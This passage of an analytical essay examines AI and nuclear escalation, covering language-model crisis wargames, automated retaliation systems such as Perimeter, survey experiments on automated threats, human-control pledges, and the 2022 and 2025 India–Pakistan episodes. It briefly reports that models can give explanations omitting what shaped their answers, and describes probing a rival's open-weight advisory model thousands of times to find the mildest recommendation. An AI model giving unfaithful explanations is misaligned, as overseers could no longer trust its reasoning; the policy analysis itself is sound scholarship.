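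### Can simulation widen a leader's options?

Keay thinks that refusing to use AI for analysis would carry its own risk. Nuclear strategy is based on a few historical crises, some theory and a limited number of wargames. A model can play out a crisis hundreds of times under different conditions, which Keay values for mapping possible paths to war, not for predicting which one leaders will take. A president might also find an option in these simulations that was missing from the plans already presented.

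Keay's own simulations cover a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war among the United States, China and Russia in 2035. They draw on doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames. A side tended to start using nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional war in a region, well before its survival as a state was in doubt. Nuclear strikes were usually limited, and most wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. These results are useful hypotheses, especially for a planner who assumes that a rival would use nuclear weapons only if its national survival were threatened.

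Keay reports that tabletop exercises with people led to similar conclusions. This is weaker support than it seems, because the model's source material included lessons from wargames and the model may have been repeating what earlier players did. Running the model a million times would show more precisely what it produces, but the results could still be wrong about Beijing.

The evidence that models find new options is also thin so far. In the benchmark's follow-up, the models rejected every listed option in 40 of 136 answers and had to propose something else. They mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. Payne's models never tried any of the concessions available to them. An account of how a crisis could unfold based on those games would therefore leave out concessions, which a frightened leader might badly need to consider. Researchers could correct this by requiring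 some runs to begin with a concession and seeing what follows.

Payne also sees simulation as a powerful tool, provided that researchers calibrate it against human reasoning. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, is stricter and argues that no wargame that relies on language models should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case, a documented and auditable argument that it is safe for that use. For now, Matlin would use such games to find faults in the models. Requiring a safety case seems right for advice during a crisis, but it is too strict for a seminar held years earlier, when people have time to argue with the results and a bad idea does little harm.

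### An adviser that the enemy can copy

Commanders usually manage staff officers partly by questioning them and tracking how good their judgement has been. Both methods work less well with a language model. Earlier research cited by Chupilkin found that models can give explanations that leave out what actually affected their answers. A record of good judgement is also hard to build, because there are almost no nuclear crises and developers replace a model long before it could have advised in several.

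Asking a different model is a better check on advice than asking the same one again, because 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed on the escalation questions by more than chance would explain.

The strongest reason to call a language model a new participant is that a rival could have a copy of the same one. Several models in the benchmark, including DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. If India learned that Pakistani planners relied on one of these, it could describe a planned strike to its own copy thousands of times and look for the version that drew the mildest recommendation. Governments have long studied the personalities of enemy leaders and generals, but they could not test a planned attack on a copy of one beforehand.

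India would still have to guess which instructions and secret documents the Pakistani staff had given the model, and whether anyone took its advice. Pakistan could make this harder by keeping the set-up secret and consulting several different models. But Pakistan could not rely on the model's caution to deter India, because in Payne's games opponents pushed hardest against the player whose restraint was most dependable.

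## Handing nuclear retaliation to machines

If predictable restraint invites pressure, a government might gain by convincing its rivals that it could not hold back, for example by letting a machine decide when to fire. The idea predates modern AI because it addresses an old problem with nuclear threats. They are hard to believe when the target can retaliate, because carrying them out would be suicidal. Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York to defend Paris, and a larger American arsenal would not have removed that doubt.

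### Giving up some control

Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two mountain climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump, the other will not believe him. But if the first moves closer to the edge, where he might slip and pull both of them down, the other may give in. Moving closer makes an accident more likely without requiring the first climber to promise anything insane.

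The added risk of war can be small and still deter. Suppose a government would gain *G* by crossing a rival's red line, but doing so carries a probability *r* of a nuclear war in which it would lose *W*. Backing down is the better choice when *r* × *W* > *G*. If *W* is a thousand times *G*, a risk of just over 0.1 percent is enough. A leader who would never choose to launch can therefore still make an effective threat if he gives up enough control to make that risk real.

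Governments have tried several ways to make nuclear retaliation credible. They have put forces on high alert, staked leaders' reputations on public threats and encouraged rivals to think a leader was mad. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan let subordinates launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances. With all these methods, someone still has to decide to fire, and may refuse.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue that an automated launch system would remove more of that doubt, because a computer doesn't factor in the harm a war would do unless someone programs it to. They compare a leader who turns on such a system to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car. The comparison has limits, because people would still have to build the system and turn it on, and they might include an override. An enemy that knew about the override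 would have less reason to believe the threat.

### Perimeter and the officer in the bunker

The Soviet Union built the closest known thing to an automated nuclear retaliation system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, it used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it tested its communications link to the leadership. If the link had failed, the leaders were presumed dead, and the system passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

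Perimeter was only partly automatic. The system determined who could launch, but a person still decided whether to. Someone had to activate it first, and it then required two separate pieces of evidence, an explosion and a lost communications link.

Perimeter also had a different purpose from Schelling's climber. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill everyone entitled to order retaliation, and Perimeter ensured that somebody could still give the order. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls it a fundamentally defensive system. Moscow kept it secret, so it could not frighten an enemy. It may have mainly benefited Soviet leaders themselves, who had less reason to launch on warning if they trusted the system to retaliate after their deaths.

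The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own "dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave too little time to respond. But there are other ways to make sure a country can retaliate after losing its leaders. Britain's submarines, for example, carry sealed letters containing the prime minister's instructions.

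### A Russian threat in three experiments

Nobody has used an automated nuclear threat to coerce a rival, so there are no historical cases to study. Schwartz and Horowitz instead ran survey experiments in Britain, and registered their predictions before collecting data. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, then considered three versions of a warning from Vladimir Putin.

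- In the *ambiguous* version, he told NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia and did not mention nuclear weapons.
- In the *non-automated* version, he said that Russia would respond to either with at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and other European countries.
- In the *automated* version, he made the same nuclear threat but said that an AI system would launch the weapon if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

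In both nuclear versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on.

The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. All of them read the ambiguous threat, and then about half read each of the two explicit nuclear threats. After the ambiguous threat, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent.

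People put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would launch the weapon than when Putin would. Under the automated threat, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent under the non-automated threat.

The wording may have exaggerated this effect. One group read that a computer would make the final decision, while the other read that Putin would, which may have reminded them that he could change his mind. Schwartz and Horowitz removed these statements for a second experiment in February 2024, with about 1,060 members of the public. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference between the two groups' willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

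The third experiment, in October 2024, used the same wording as the second. Its participants were 117 members of parliament (MPs), each of whom considered all three versions.

| Average answer from MPs | Ambiguous | Non-automated | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
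| Chance of mistaken nuclear use if NATO does not cross it | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs' results reverse part of the pattern in the second experiment. The MPs found the automated threat no more credible than the non-automated one, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line, a net shift of roughly ten people. If automation had no effect, a shift at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time.

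Schwartz and Horowitz had expected people to back down because they found the threat more credible, but that cannot explain the MPs' answers. They suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and may have chosen the safer course because the worst outcome was so terrible. Alternatively, MPs may have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for giving in to an unprecedented machine. No experiment has tested either explanation yet.

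The effect on MPs was also small. If the scale runs from 1 to 7, as such scales usually do, the average MP still leaned towards crossing the line when facing the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz's 2026 article says that automation made the threats more credible and people more willing to back down. The first experiment supported both claims, but each of the others clearly supported only one.

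The public and MPs also disagreed about the risk of accidents. In the first experiment, the public put the chance of a mistaken launch more than 13 percentage points higher with automation than without it. Among MPs, the difference was under two points and not statistically significant. Schwartz and Horowitz think politicians may have more faith in the testing a country would do before using such a system. If so, that is worrying, because nobody can test a launch system against a real nuclear crisis.

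Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that fear of accidents could help the country making the threat, since brinkmanship works by frightening the other side. But the survey asked about accidents that would happen even if NATO obeyed. If *m* is the chance of such an accident, obeying reduces the risk of war only from *r* to *m*, so it is the better choice when (*r* − *m*) × *W* > *G*. In the first experiment, automation raised the public's estimate of *r* by about 12 points and of *m* by about 13. By those estimates, obeying the automated threat would reduce the risk of war no more than obeying Putin would.

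The MPs' averages show much the same thing. Crossing the line added about 12 points of risk under the non-automated threat and 11 under the automated one. Fear of accidents might still make a government give in if that ended the crisis and Russia turned the machine off, but if Russia left it on, the government would still be in danger after conceding.

The experiments also took for granted that the machine was on, which is the hardest part of such a threat to prove. Intelligence agencies could photograph a missile on alert, but they would struggle to confirm that nobody in Moscow could stop the software. A real government might therefore treat the threat as a bluff. Even in the experiments, explicit threats partly backfired on Russia. Compared with the ambiguous threat, they made the public more hostile to Russia, more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up British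 nuclear weapons.

### Leadership strikes and automatic retaliation in Korea

The fear behind Perimeter is strongest today on the Korean Peninsula. South Korea plans to counter the North's nuclear weapons with conventional forces in three ways. Under Kill Chain, it would strike North Korean missiles and launchers if it saw clear signs of an imminent attack. Its missile defences would try to intercept any missiles the North still managed to fire. Under Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, it would attack the North's leaders and command posts with missiles and special forces.

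In September 2016, after North Korea's fifth nuclear test, South Korea announced the third part of its defence strategy, a threat to attack the North's leaders. Strategists call such an attack decapitation. South Korea has since displayed the Hyunmoo-5, a missile designed to reach deep bunkers with a conventional warhead of about eight tonnes. The threat makes sense for a country without nuclear weapons, because one man controls the North's arsenal and presumably wants to live.

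North Korea responded to the threat of an attack on its leadership with a September 2022 law that gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear forces. If a hostile attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance. It also allows nuclear use when North Korea judges that an attack on its leadership, even a non-nuclear one, is approaching. North Korea is warning South Korea that killing Kim to prevent a nuclear attack would instead cause one.

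Perimeter required evidence of a nuclear explosion, but the automatic provision in North Korea's law requires only an attack that endangers the command system. A conventional missile could do that, and perhaps a cyberattack that cut communications could too. North Korean officers who lost contact with Pyongyang during a war might not know whether Kim was dead, whether a cable had broken or whether their own side had shut down a network to protect it.

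The word "automatically" could simply describe standing orders to officers, an old form of delegation that needs no computer, so it does not establish that North Korea has a launch machine. North Korean state media have reported exercises with a nuclear management system whose name translates roughly as "nuclear trigger", but they have revealed little about how it works. Kim has publicly promoted AI for drones, but that is not evidence that North Korea uses it in nuclear command. Outsiders do not know who would receive launch authority if he died, what evidence that person would need or whether a person would be involved at all.

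More is publicly known about South Korea, whose armed forces plan to use AI to help analyse surveillance data. This matters for Kill Chain, the country's pre-emptive strike plan, because launchers may be exposed for only a short time. There is no public evidence that software could order a strike, but AI could still affect the decision by misclassifying protective movements as launch preparations.

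Each side's plan gives the other a reason to act early. If South Korean leaders believe the North would retaliate automatically, they have good reason not to attack Kim. But if they also think war is unavoidable, they have a reason to destroy every launcher at once, or to disable the command network before it can send the order. In a series of wargames run by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite, many players who had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with that ability went on to launch a nuclear attack.

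North Korea could reassure Seoul by stating that a person would always have to confirm a launch. But South Korean planners could then hope that the person might hesitate, and the law was meant to remove that hope.

### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons use in some form, though their statements differ in what they cover. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea.

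| State | Commitment |
|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (2026) |
| United Kingdom | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times (2022) |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (2022) |
| Russia | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement (2026) |
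| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the United States) |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" (2026) |
| Pakistan | Support for the principle, and a call for all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

The Chinese commitment comes from a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, note that it resembles an earlier joint document by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. But the earlier document also covers actions that inform a decision, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. Only the earlier document would therefore cover an AI system that told a president an attack was under way.

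Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which would cover far more than nuclear weapons. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, so officials who later disagree about what the two men meant will have no text to consult.

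The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It is not legally binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

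France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. These votes do not show that the nine want machines to launch nuclear weapons. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* reports that France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected because the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan said the resolution missed some of the risks and ignored differences in how states run their nuclear forces.

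The American position on military AI in general has hardened, though. The United States supported a broader resolution in 2024 but opposed it a year later, saying that it might lead to centralised global control of the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In early December 2026, the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control of these weapons, at a meeting that the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*.

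### What "human control" leaves open

The US Defense Department considers a person "in the loop" if a weapon needs that person to select and authorise its targets. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon but does not have to approve each attack. Few governments would say that humans control a nuclear launch system if they can only veto a launch, but most of the pledges do not rule out such a system. Russia has objected to including "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it. Pakistan used the phrase in its statement of support.

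Timing is a harder problem, because a leader who turns on an automatic launch system has made a human decision, even if the machine launches a week later. The leader chose the conditions and may have understood them well. North Korea could make the same argument about its law, since people would have made the plan in advance. A useful pledge would therefore have to require a human decision after the triggering event, by someone who can still refuse. Perimeter would meet that requirement, but the automated threat in the British experiments would not.

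The pledges are also vague about how much of the human's work a machine may take over. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, people in nuclear command have historically checked the system's information, dealt with technical faults and made the launch decision. A government could automate the first two jobs and still keep its promise about the launch decision. The president would then decide on the basis of a warning, and perhaps an AI adviser's recommendation, that no person had checked.

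No pledge of human control includes a way to verify it. A government would be reluctant to let inspectors examine its nuclear command software, and it could change the software after they left. This makes such pledges hard to trust, just as it makes it hard to prove that a threat is automated. States could discuss technical "firebreaks", which the Arms Control Association describes as automatic barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. These would protect a state from its own mistakes even if its rivals did not install them.

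### More triggers for an old device

AI would do little to make a system like Perimeter cheaper. Much of the cost is in bunkers, sensors and communications that can survive an attack, and the rest needs only simple logic. Nuclear explosions are also easy to detect without AI.

AI would matter more by allowing a government to automate its response to smaller provocations. The Russian system in the experiments had to distinguish NATO strike aircraft from patrols, transport planes and flights that turn back. Machine-learning classifiers might do this well enough to tempt a government to rely on them. But military flights are far more common than nuclear explosions, which gives the system many more chances to make a mistake. If it checked 100 harmless flights a day and misidentified one in 10,000 as an attack, it would make that mistake about once every 100 days, and its automated response would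 start a nuclear war.

The trigger could also be hard for both sides to understand. A deterrent threat depends on the other side knowing what it must not do. If a learned classifier decided what counted as a strike aircraft, NATO could not be sure which flights were safe, and Russian officials might not know either. AI warning systems are opaque in the same way, but with automated retaliation nobody could question the result before the launch.

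Governments have therefore long been tempted to give up control, and AI mainly increases the number of situations in which they could do so. The old safeguard, a person who can check the machine's report against other evidence and refuse to launch, would still stop most of these mistakes. But that person would also make the threat of retaliation less credible, so the governments most tempted by automation have the strongest reason to remove the safeguard.

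## What two South Asian episodes show

In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan did not fire back. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days with missiles and drones, and neither used a nuclear weapon. AI played no known part in the first episode and a poorly documented part in the second. The episodes are therefore useful for checking the amplification view, since AI can hardly have created a danger that existed without it. They also tested the hotlines and agreements between the two countries.

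### The missile that fell on Mian Channu

The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the missile's flight from official statements. At 6:43 pm on 9 March, Pakistan's air force detected a fast object about 100 kilometres inside India, near the town of Sirsa. It flew south-west for 70 to 80 kilometres, turned north-west and crossed the border three minutes after being detected. Less than four minutes later it crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, damaging some property but hurting nobody. It was very likely a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. The BrahMos appears to have no self-destruct mechanism that India could have used to stop it.

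Pakistani officers knew roughly how fast the object was flying and where it was heading, but they probably didn't see the launch. Indian officials later said that the missile came from near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from Sirsa, a distance it would have covered in three to four minutes. *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, published by CASS, a think tank in Islamabad, maintains that Pakistan tracked the missile from launch. But Pakistan's own figures give an average speed of about 2,000 kilometres an hour over Pakistan, well below the Mach 2.5 to 3 that its air force reported. Either the missile slowed down or the tracking was less precise than officials admitted.

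Radar could not show what the missile carried, and the two countries disagree about what it can carry. The US Air Force's intelligence centre lists the BrahMos as conventional, and India treats it that way, but many Pakistani analysts call it nuclear-capable. A conventional missile can therefore create the same risks as a dual-capable one if the country under fire believes it might be nuclear-capable. Pakistan's military spokesman called this missile "certainly unarmed", but only the next day, when the wreckage was on the ground.

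By then, according to The Caravan's *Playing with Fire* (2022), senior Pakistani officers thought India had lost control of a missile during a test. Indian defence sources gave the more worrying explanation that the missile had followed the route it would have taken in a war. The Federation of American Scientists infers that the missile's crew may have loaded wartime waypoints without selecting a final target.

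Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed sources who said that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was amiss. The timing also helped. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) points out that a ceasefire in Kashmir had held for a year, and that Pakistan was busy with its Afghan border and India with its Chinese one. A single missile heading toward no important target also made little sense as an attack. Pakistan still put bases and strike aircraft on alert, reportedly for five days.

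India made the launch unnecessarily hard for Pakistan to interpret. Pakistani officials said that nobody in India used the military hotline, and the Indian government took two days to publicly acknowledge the launch. Indian sources told ThePrint that they had informed Pakistan before its press conference on 10 March. Even if that is true, Pakistani commanders got no explanation while the missile was in flight.

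India first blamed a technical malfunction. In August 2022 it dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry found they had departed from standard procedure, as Kadidal (2022) reported for Janes. The air force later told a court that the crew had not unplugged the missile's combat connectors before moving the launcher.

Atia Ali Kazmi, of the Islamabad think tank CISS, argues that India fired deliberately. The missile had several safeguards, one of the dismissed officers called it a "live weapon", and Kazmi infers that someone had programmed Mian Channu as the target. Khalid Kidwai, who used to run Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, also said that "the launch was no accident", according to The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*. Carelessness explains the same facts at least as well, and a government probing Pakistan's defences would have had little reason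 to embarrass itself and sack its own officers. But even if Kidwai is wrong, an officer who shares his opinion will be quicker to assume an attack when the next missile appears.

### If software had followed the same flight

AI could not have shown Pakistan a launch that its radars missed. Once the radars had a track, a classifier trained on Indian missile tests might have identified the missile as a BrahMos within seconds. Somebody would have had to decide beforehand whether to classify the BrahMos as "conventional" or "nuclear-capable", which the two governments dispute. An officer with four minutes to act would be unlikely to question the answer stored in the database.

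The software's interpretation of India's intentions would have depended on its training. If its developers had trained it on real Indian launches, all of which were tests, it might have classified this one as a test until the missile turned towards the border. If they had instead trained it on the routes an Indian attack would probably follow, it might have found a very close match and raised an alarm, even though India was not starting a war.

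The officers' reasons for doubt came from outside the radar picture. There was only one missile, and there was no crisis. Developers could include both facts in an AI system, which might then have reached the same conclusion sooner. It could also have projected where the missile would land, although the missile had already turned and could have turned again.

Saima Aman Sial, writing for CISS, fears that an air-defence system able to respond autonomously could have misread the launch and retaliated, with catastrophic results. This danger comes mostly from letting a machine fire at India. If a classifier had only advised people, they could still have noticed that something was odd, though a very high confidence score might have made them less likely to check.

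The clearest case for more automation is on the Indian side. One of the dismissed officers alleged in his court petition that colleagues had overridden on-screen safety messages and ignored a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. A lock that prevented a launch while the vehicle was being readied for the road would have worked better than a warning, and engineers have known how to build such locks for decades.

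### Four days in May 2025

The second episode began with a massacre. The sequence of events below comes from *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) by the political scientist Christopher Clary, who warned that parts of it would change as more evidence appeared.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 22 April | Gunmen kill 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blames Pakistan. |
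| 7 May | India strikes nine sites that it links to militants. Pakistan apparently shoots down several Indian aircraft. |
| 7–9 May | India reports waves of Pakistani drones on two nights, which Pakistan denies sending. India attacks Pakistani air-defence radars with drones. |
| 9 May | New intelligence alarms Washington. Vice President JD Vance telephones Narendra Modi, India's prime minister. |
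| Night of 9–10 May | Pakistan fires short-range ballistic missiles. India strikes at least 11 sites, including Nur Khan air base near Islamabad. |
| 10 May | Pakistan's military says that the body controlling its nuclear weapons will meet. Three hours later the defence minister says no meeting is scheduled. The two armies agree a ceasefire by hotline. |

Each government describes its part as a response. ORF America, the Washington branch of an Indian think tank, says India retaliated in kind and then hit air bases after Pakistan escalated. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, that the attack on Nur Khan left his country with "no option but to retaliate". Yet India had apparently shot down a Pakistani missile near Sirsa about three hours before it struck Nur Khan. Clary doubts that either side could have known that night whose turn it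 was to respond.

### How much of the fighting involved AI

The Indian and Pakistani armed forces had both invested in AI by May 2025, or have since. Khan lists automated air-defence networks and AI-assisted surveillance in India, and AI research centres in Pakistan's air force. In February 2026, Pakistan's air force held an exercise, Golden Eagle, that combined AI-enabled operations with crewed aircraft, strike drones and loitering munitions. However, Khan does not identify any decision in May 2025 that depended on AI.

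Zamir Akram (2026), a former Pakistani ambassador, makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia*. He argues that AI-assisted targeting put the two countries on an "escalation elevator", much faster than the usual ladder. He doesn't name a strike in which this happened. Even if AI helped to choose targets, it did not set the pace of the fighting, which took three days to move from militant camps to major air bases, with pauses for briefings and telephone calls.

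People can speed up a war without AI by delegating decisions. In Global Southasia's *Southasia remains the world's likeliest nuclear flashpoint* (2026), the Indian analyst Sushant Singh reports that Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the conflict, has described the military as having a free hand. Officers made decisions about escalation under time pressure and with limited political oversight. Khan worries that automated systems could move faster than politicians can intervene, and commanders with a free hand pose much the same risk.

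Drones caused more confusion than AI did. Because Pakistan denied the first drone raid, many Pakistanis saw India's counterattack on 8 May as fresh aggression. India said it had answered "with the same intensity", but its targets included Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's two largest cities, while Pakistan's drones had gone to smaller places. According to Indian press reports, many of Pakistan's drones were crude and sent to clutter radar screens and probe air defences. Armed forces will want to use AI to sort the few dangerous drones from several hundred decoys, so both sides may well use it in the next such raid.

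The conflict tested how a state responds to missiles that could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. India used the BrahMos in combat against Pakistan for the first time, and Akram calls this irresponsible because he regards the missile as a nuclear delivery vehicle. Pakistan used its Fatah missiles, and Akram says it held back the Babur and Shaheen, which it has assigned to nuclear missions. Pakistan did not respond as if each BrahMos might be nuclear. India had announced limited aims, and by the last night it had been firing conventional weapons for three days, so Pakistan had good reason to expect another conventional warhead. A BrahMos fired at the start of an unexplained attack would be much harder to judge, with or without AI.

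### Did India attack a nuclear site?

Nur Khan air base shares a cantonment with the Strategic Plans Division, which handles Pakistan's nuclear planning. The division's offices are more than a kilometre from the base, and India did not hit them. Clary concludes that India was still "several doors away" from attacking nuclear forces. Pakistan may not have seen it that way. Indian media reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistani officers feared their command system would be attacked next.

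A more alarming rumour was that India had bombed a nuclear store in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha air base. An Indian air marshal denied it, and in May 2025 Clary found minimal evidence for it. In August 2026, however, Chauhan said that something had hit the hills. According to NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026), it was probably a Harop, a loitering munition that circles in search of a target and then dives into it. It was looking for radars near Sargodha when it ran low on fuel and accidentally hit a hill.

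The NDTV title goes further than Chauhan did. Singh thinks the incident was dangerous, but writes that Chauhan's account does not establish an attack on a nuclear storage site. In IANS's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026), the retired Indian general Dhruv Katoch said that the hills were hit "very, very accurately" and that Washington took an interest only after that. If Singh is right that the impact was on 10 May, Katoch has the order wrong, because Vance had called Modi the evening before. KP Fabian, a former Indian diplomat, made a better point in the same article when he said that Pakistan might have mistaken a stray drone for a planned attack.

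Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote in September 2026 that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear-weapons infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation, adding that India "launched such an attack" in 2025. The public evidence supports only that an Indian weapon hit a hill in an area associated with Pakistan's nuclear forces, and that India deliberately struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear planners. India denies aiming at the hills, and no independent analysis has established that it damaged a nuclear facility. Chauhan's account does not involve AI, and a drone can home in on radar signals without machine learning.

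This danger also arose without AI. Engineers could reduce it with a simple boundary in the drone's navigation software to keep it away from the hills. A weapon that recognised targets by their appearance would add another way to hit the wrong place, and its owner might be slow to find out why. India took 15 months to offer Pakistan a public explanation even when the cause was as plain as low fuel.

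### Forgeries, old footage and a hoax call

A fake about the Kirana Hills needed no AI. The fact-checking site Factly traced one video of the supposed attack to 2015. Debunking the video did not settle whether the hills had been hit. A weapon had hit them, so people who took the fake as proof that nothing had happened were also wrong.

*How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia*, by the Pakistani researcher Adan Mirza in Modern Diplomacy, describes more sophisticated forgeries, including AI-made satellite images, a deepfake of Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat, and audio of a senior commander declaring a nuclear alert. The audio would be the most dangerous, but Mirza doesn't trace its origin or show that any official believed it. Mirza also accuses Indian television channels of passing off recycled or AI-generated clips as battle footage.

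Officials spread falsehoods too. Early on 10 May, Pakistan's military spokesman claimed India had fired six missiles that landed in Indian Punjab, five of them on the city of Amritsar. Clary found no evidence for this. He suggests Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile attack or misread signs of the real Indian strike that soon followed.

The forgery that came closest to causing a war was a much earlier phone call, made during the crisis over the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Someone posing as India's foreign minister reportedly called Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action. Sial writes that the call nearly brought the two countries to the brink before officials identified it as a hoax. The caller reached Zardari without a cloned voice, and officials could still guard against a cloned one by calling back on a known line.

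Governments can also dismiss real events as fakes. The Caravan reported that in 2022, Indian embassy officials in Washington told a US congressional staffer that Pakistan had made up the missile. Such denials become easier to believe when convincing forgeries are common.

### What two safe outcomes can prove

Two episodes without nuclear use are weak evidence of how likely it was. If each had carried a 30 percent chance of nuclear war, both would still have ended safely about half the time. By the usual 95 percent standard, two safe outcomes cannot rule out a risk as high as 78 percent per episode, and they are also consistent with a risk close to zero.

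The two episodes show that surprise, ambiguity, near misses and forgeries can all occur between India and Pakistan without AI, which is good evidence for the amplification view. But they cannot rule out that AI would create new problems, because no AI system is known to have failed in either case. Both also took place between hostile neighbours, where the two views are hardest to tell apart. What is known about the episodes is still changing, as Chauhan's disclosure showed.

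*Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), by the British think tank BASIC, attributes restraint in such crises partly to "mutual confidence" that neither side will force the other to choose between a humiliating defeat and nuclear escalation. Better software may not weaken that confidence, but overconfidence could. Singh thinks commanders on both sides came out of the May 2025 crisis believing they had total control over escalation.

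Pakistan has since created an Army Rocket Force Command. Akram says this new conventional force is kept separate from Pakistan's nuclear missiles to avoid unintended escalation. Separation is the old remedy for payload ambiguity, and it could help software as well as people, because a classifier that recognised a conventional launcher would have some basis for judging what kind of warhead it carried. But Akram also wants Pakistan to "seamlessly integrate" its nuclear capabilities with conventional ones such as the rocket force, and to consider deploying nuclear weapons as India has. If that meant sharing bases or command networks, it would undo much of the benefit of separation.

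### Which agreements would help

The table shows how far three arrangements between India and Pakistan cover dangers that AI could worsen.

| Danger | Military hotline | 1988 agreement not to attack nuclear facilities | 2005 missile-test agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software mistakes a test for an attack | Helps if someone answers in time | No | Ballistic missiles only |
| An autonomous weapon strays into a nuclear site | Allows an explanation afterwards | Forbids attacks but does little about accidents | No |
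| A forged message or video | Allows a direct denial | No | No |
| AI finds hidden missile launchers | No | No | No |

The 2005 agreement requires India and Pakistan to give at least 72 hours' notice of a ballistic missile test and to keep test flights from approaching or landing close to the border or the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, contrasts this rule with India's two days of silence, but the rule does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. The gap has lasted because Pakistan has nuclear-capable cruise missiles, while India says its own are conventional and does not want an agreement that treats them like nuclear ones. The Stimson Center article adds that India preferred to correct its procedures on its own, since a new agreement would have looked like a concession.

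Extending the notice rule to cruise missiles would be worthwhile, and it would give warning software a reliable list of tests. It would not have prevented the 2022 scare, because India could not have announced an accidental launch in advance. It might even have made the missile more alarming, because Pakistani officers who knew that India had announced no test could not have explained it as a test gone wrong.

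The 1988 agreement is better suited to deliberate attacks than to the incidents of 2025. Nur Khan is an air base, and India says the impact in the Kirana Hills was unintentional. The agreement would be more useful if both sides also promised to report any weapon that came down near a nuclear site, however it was guided.

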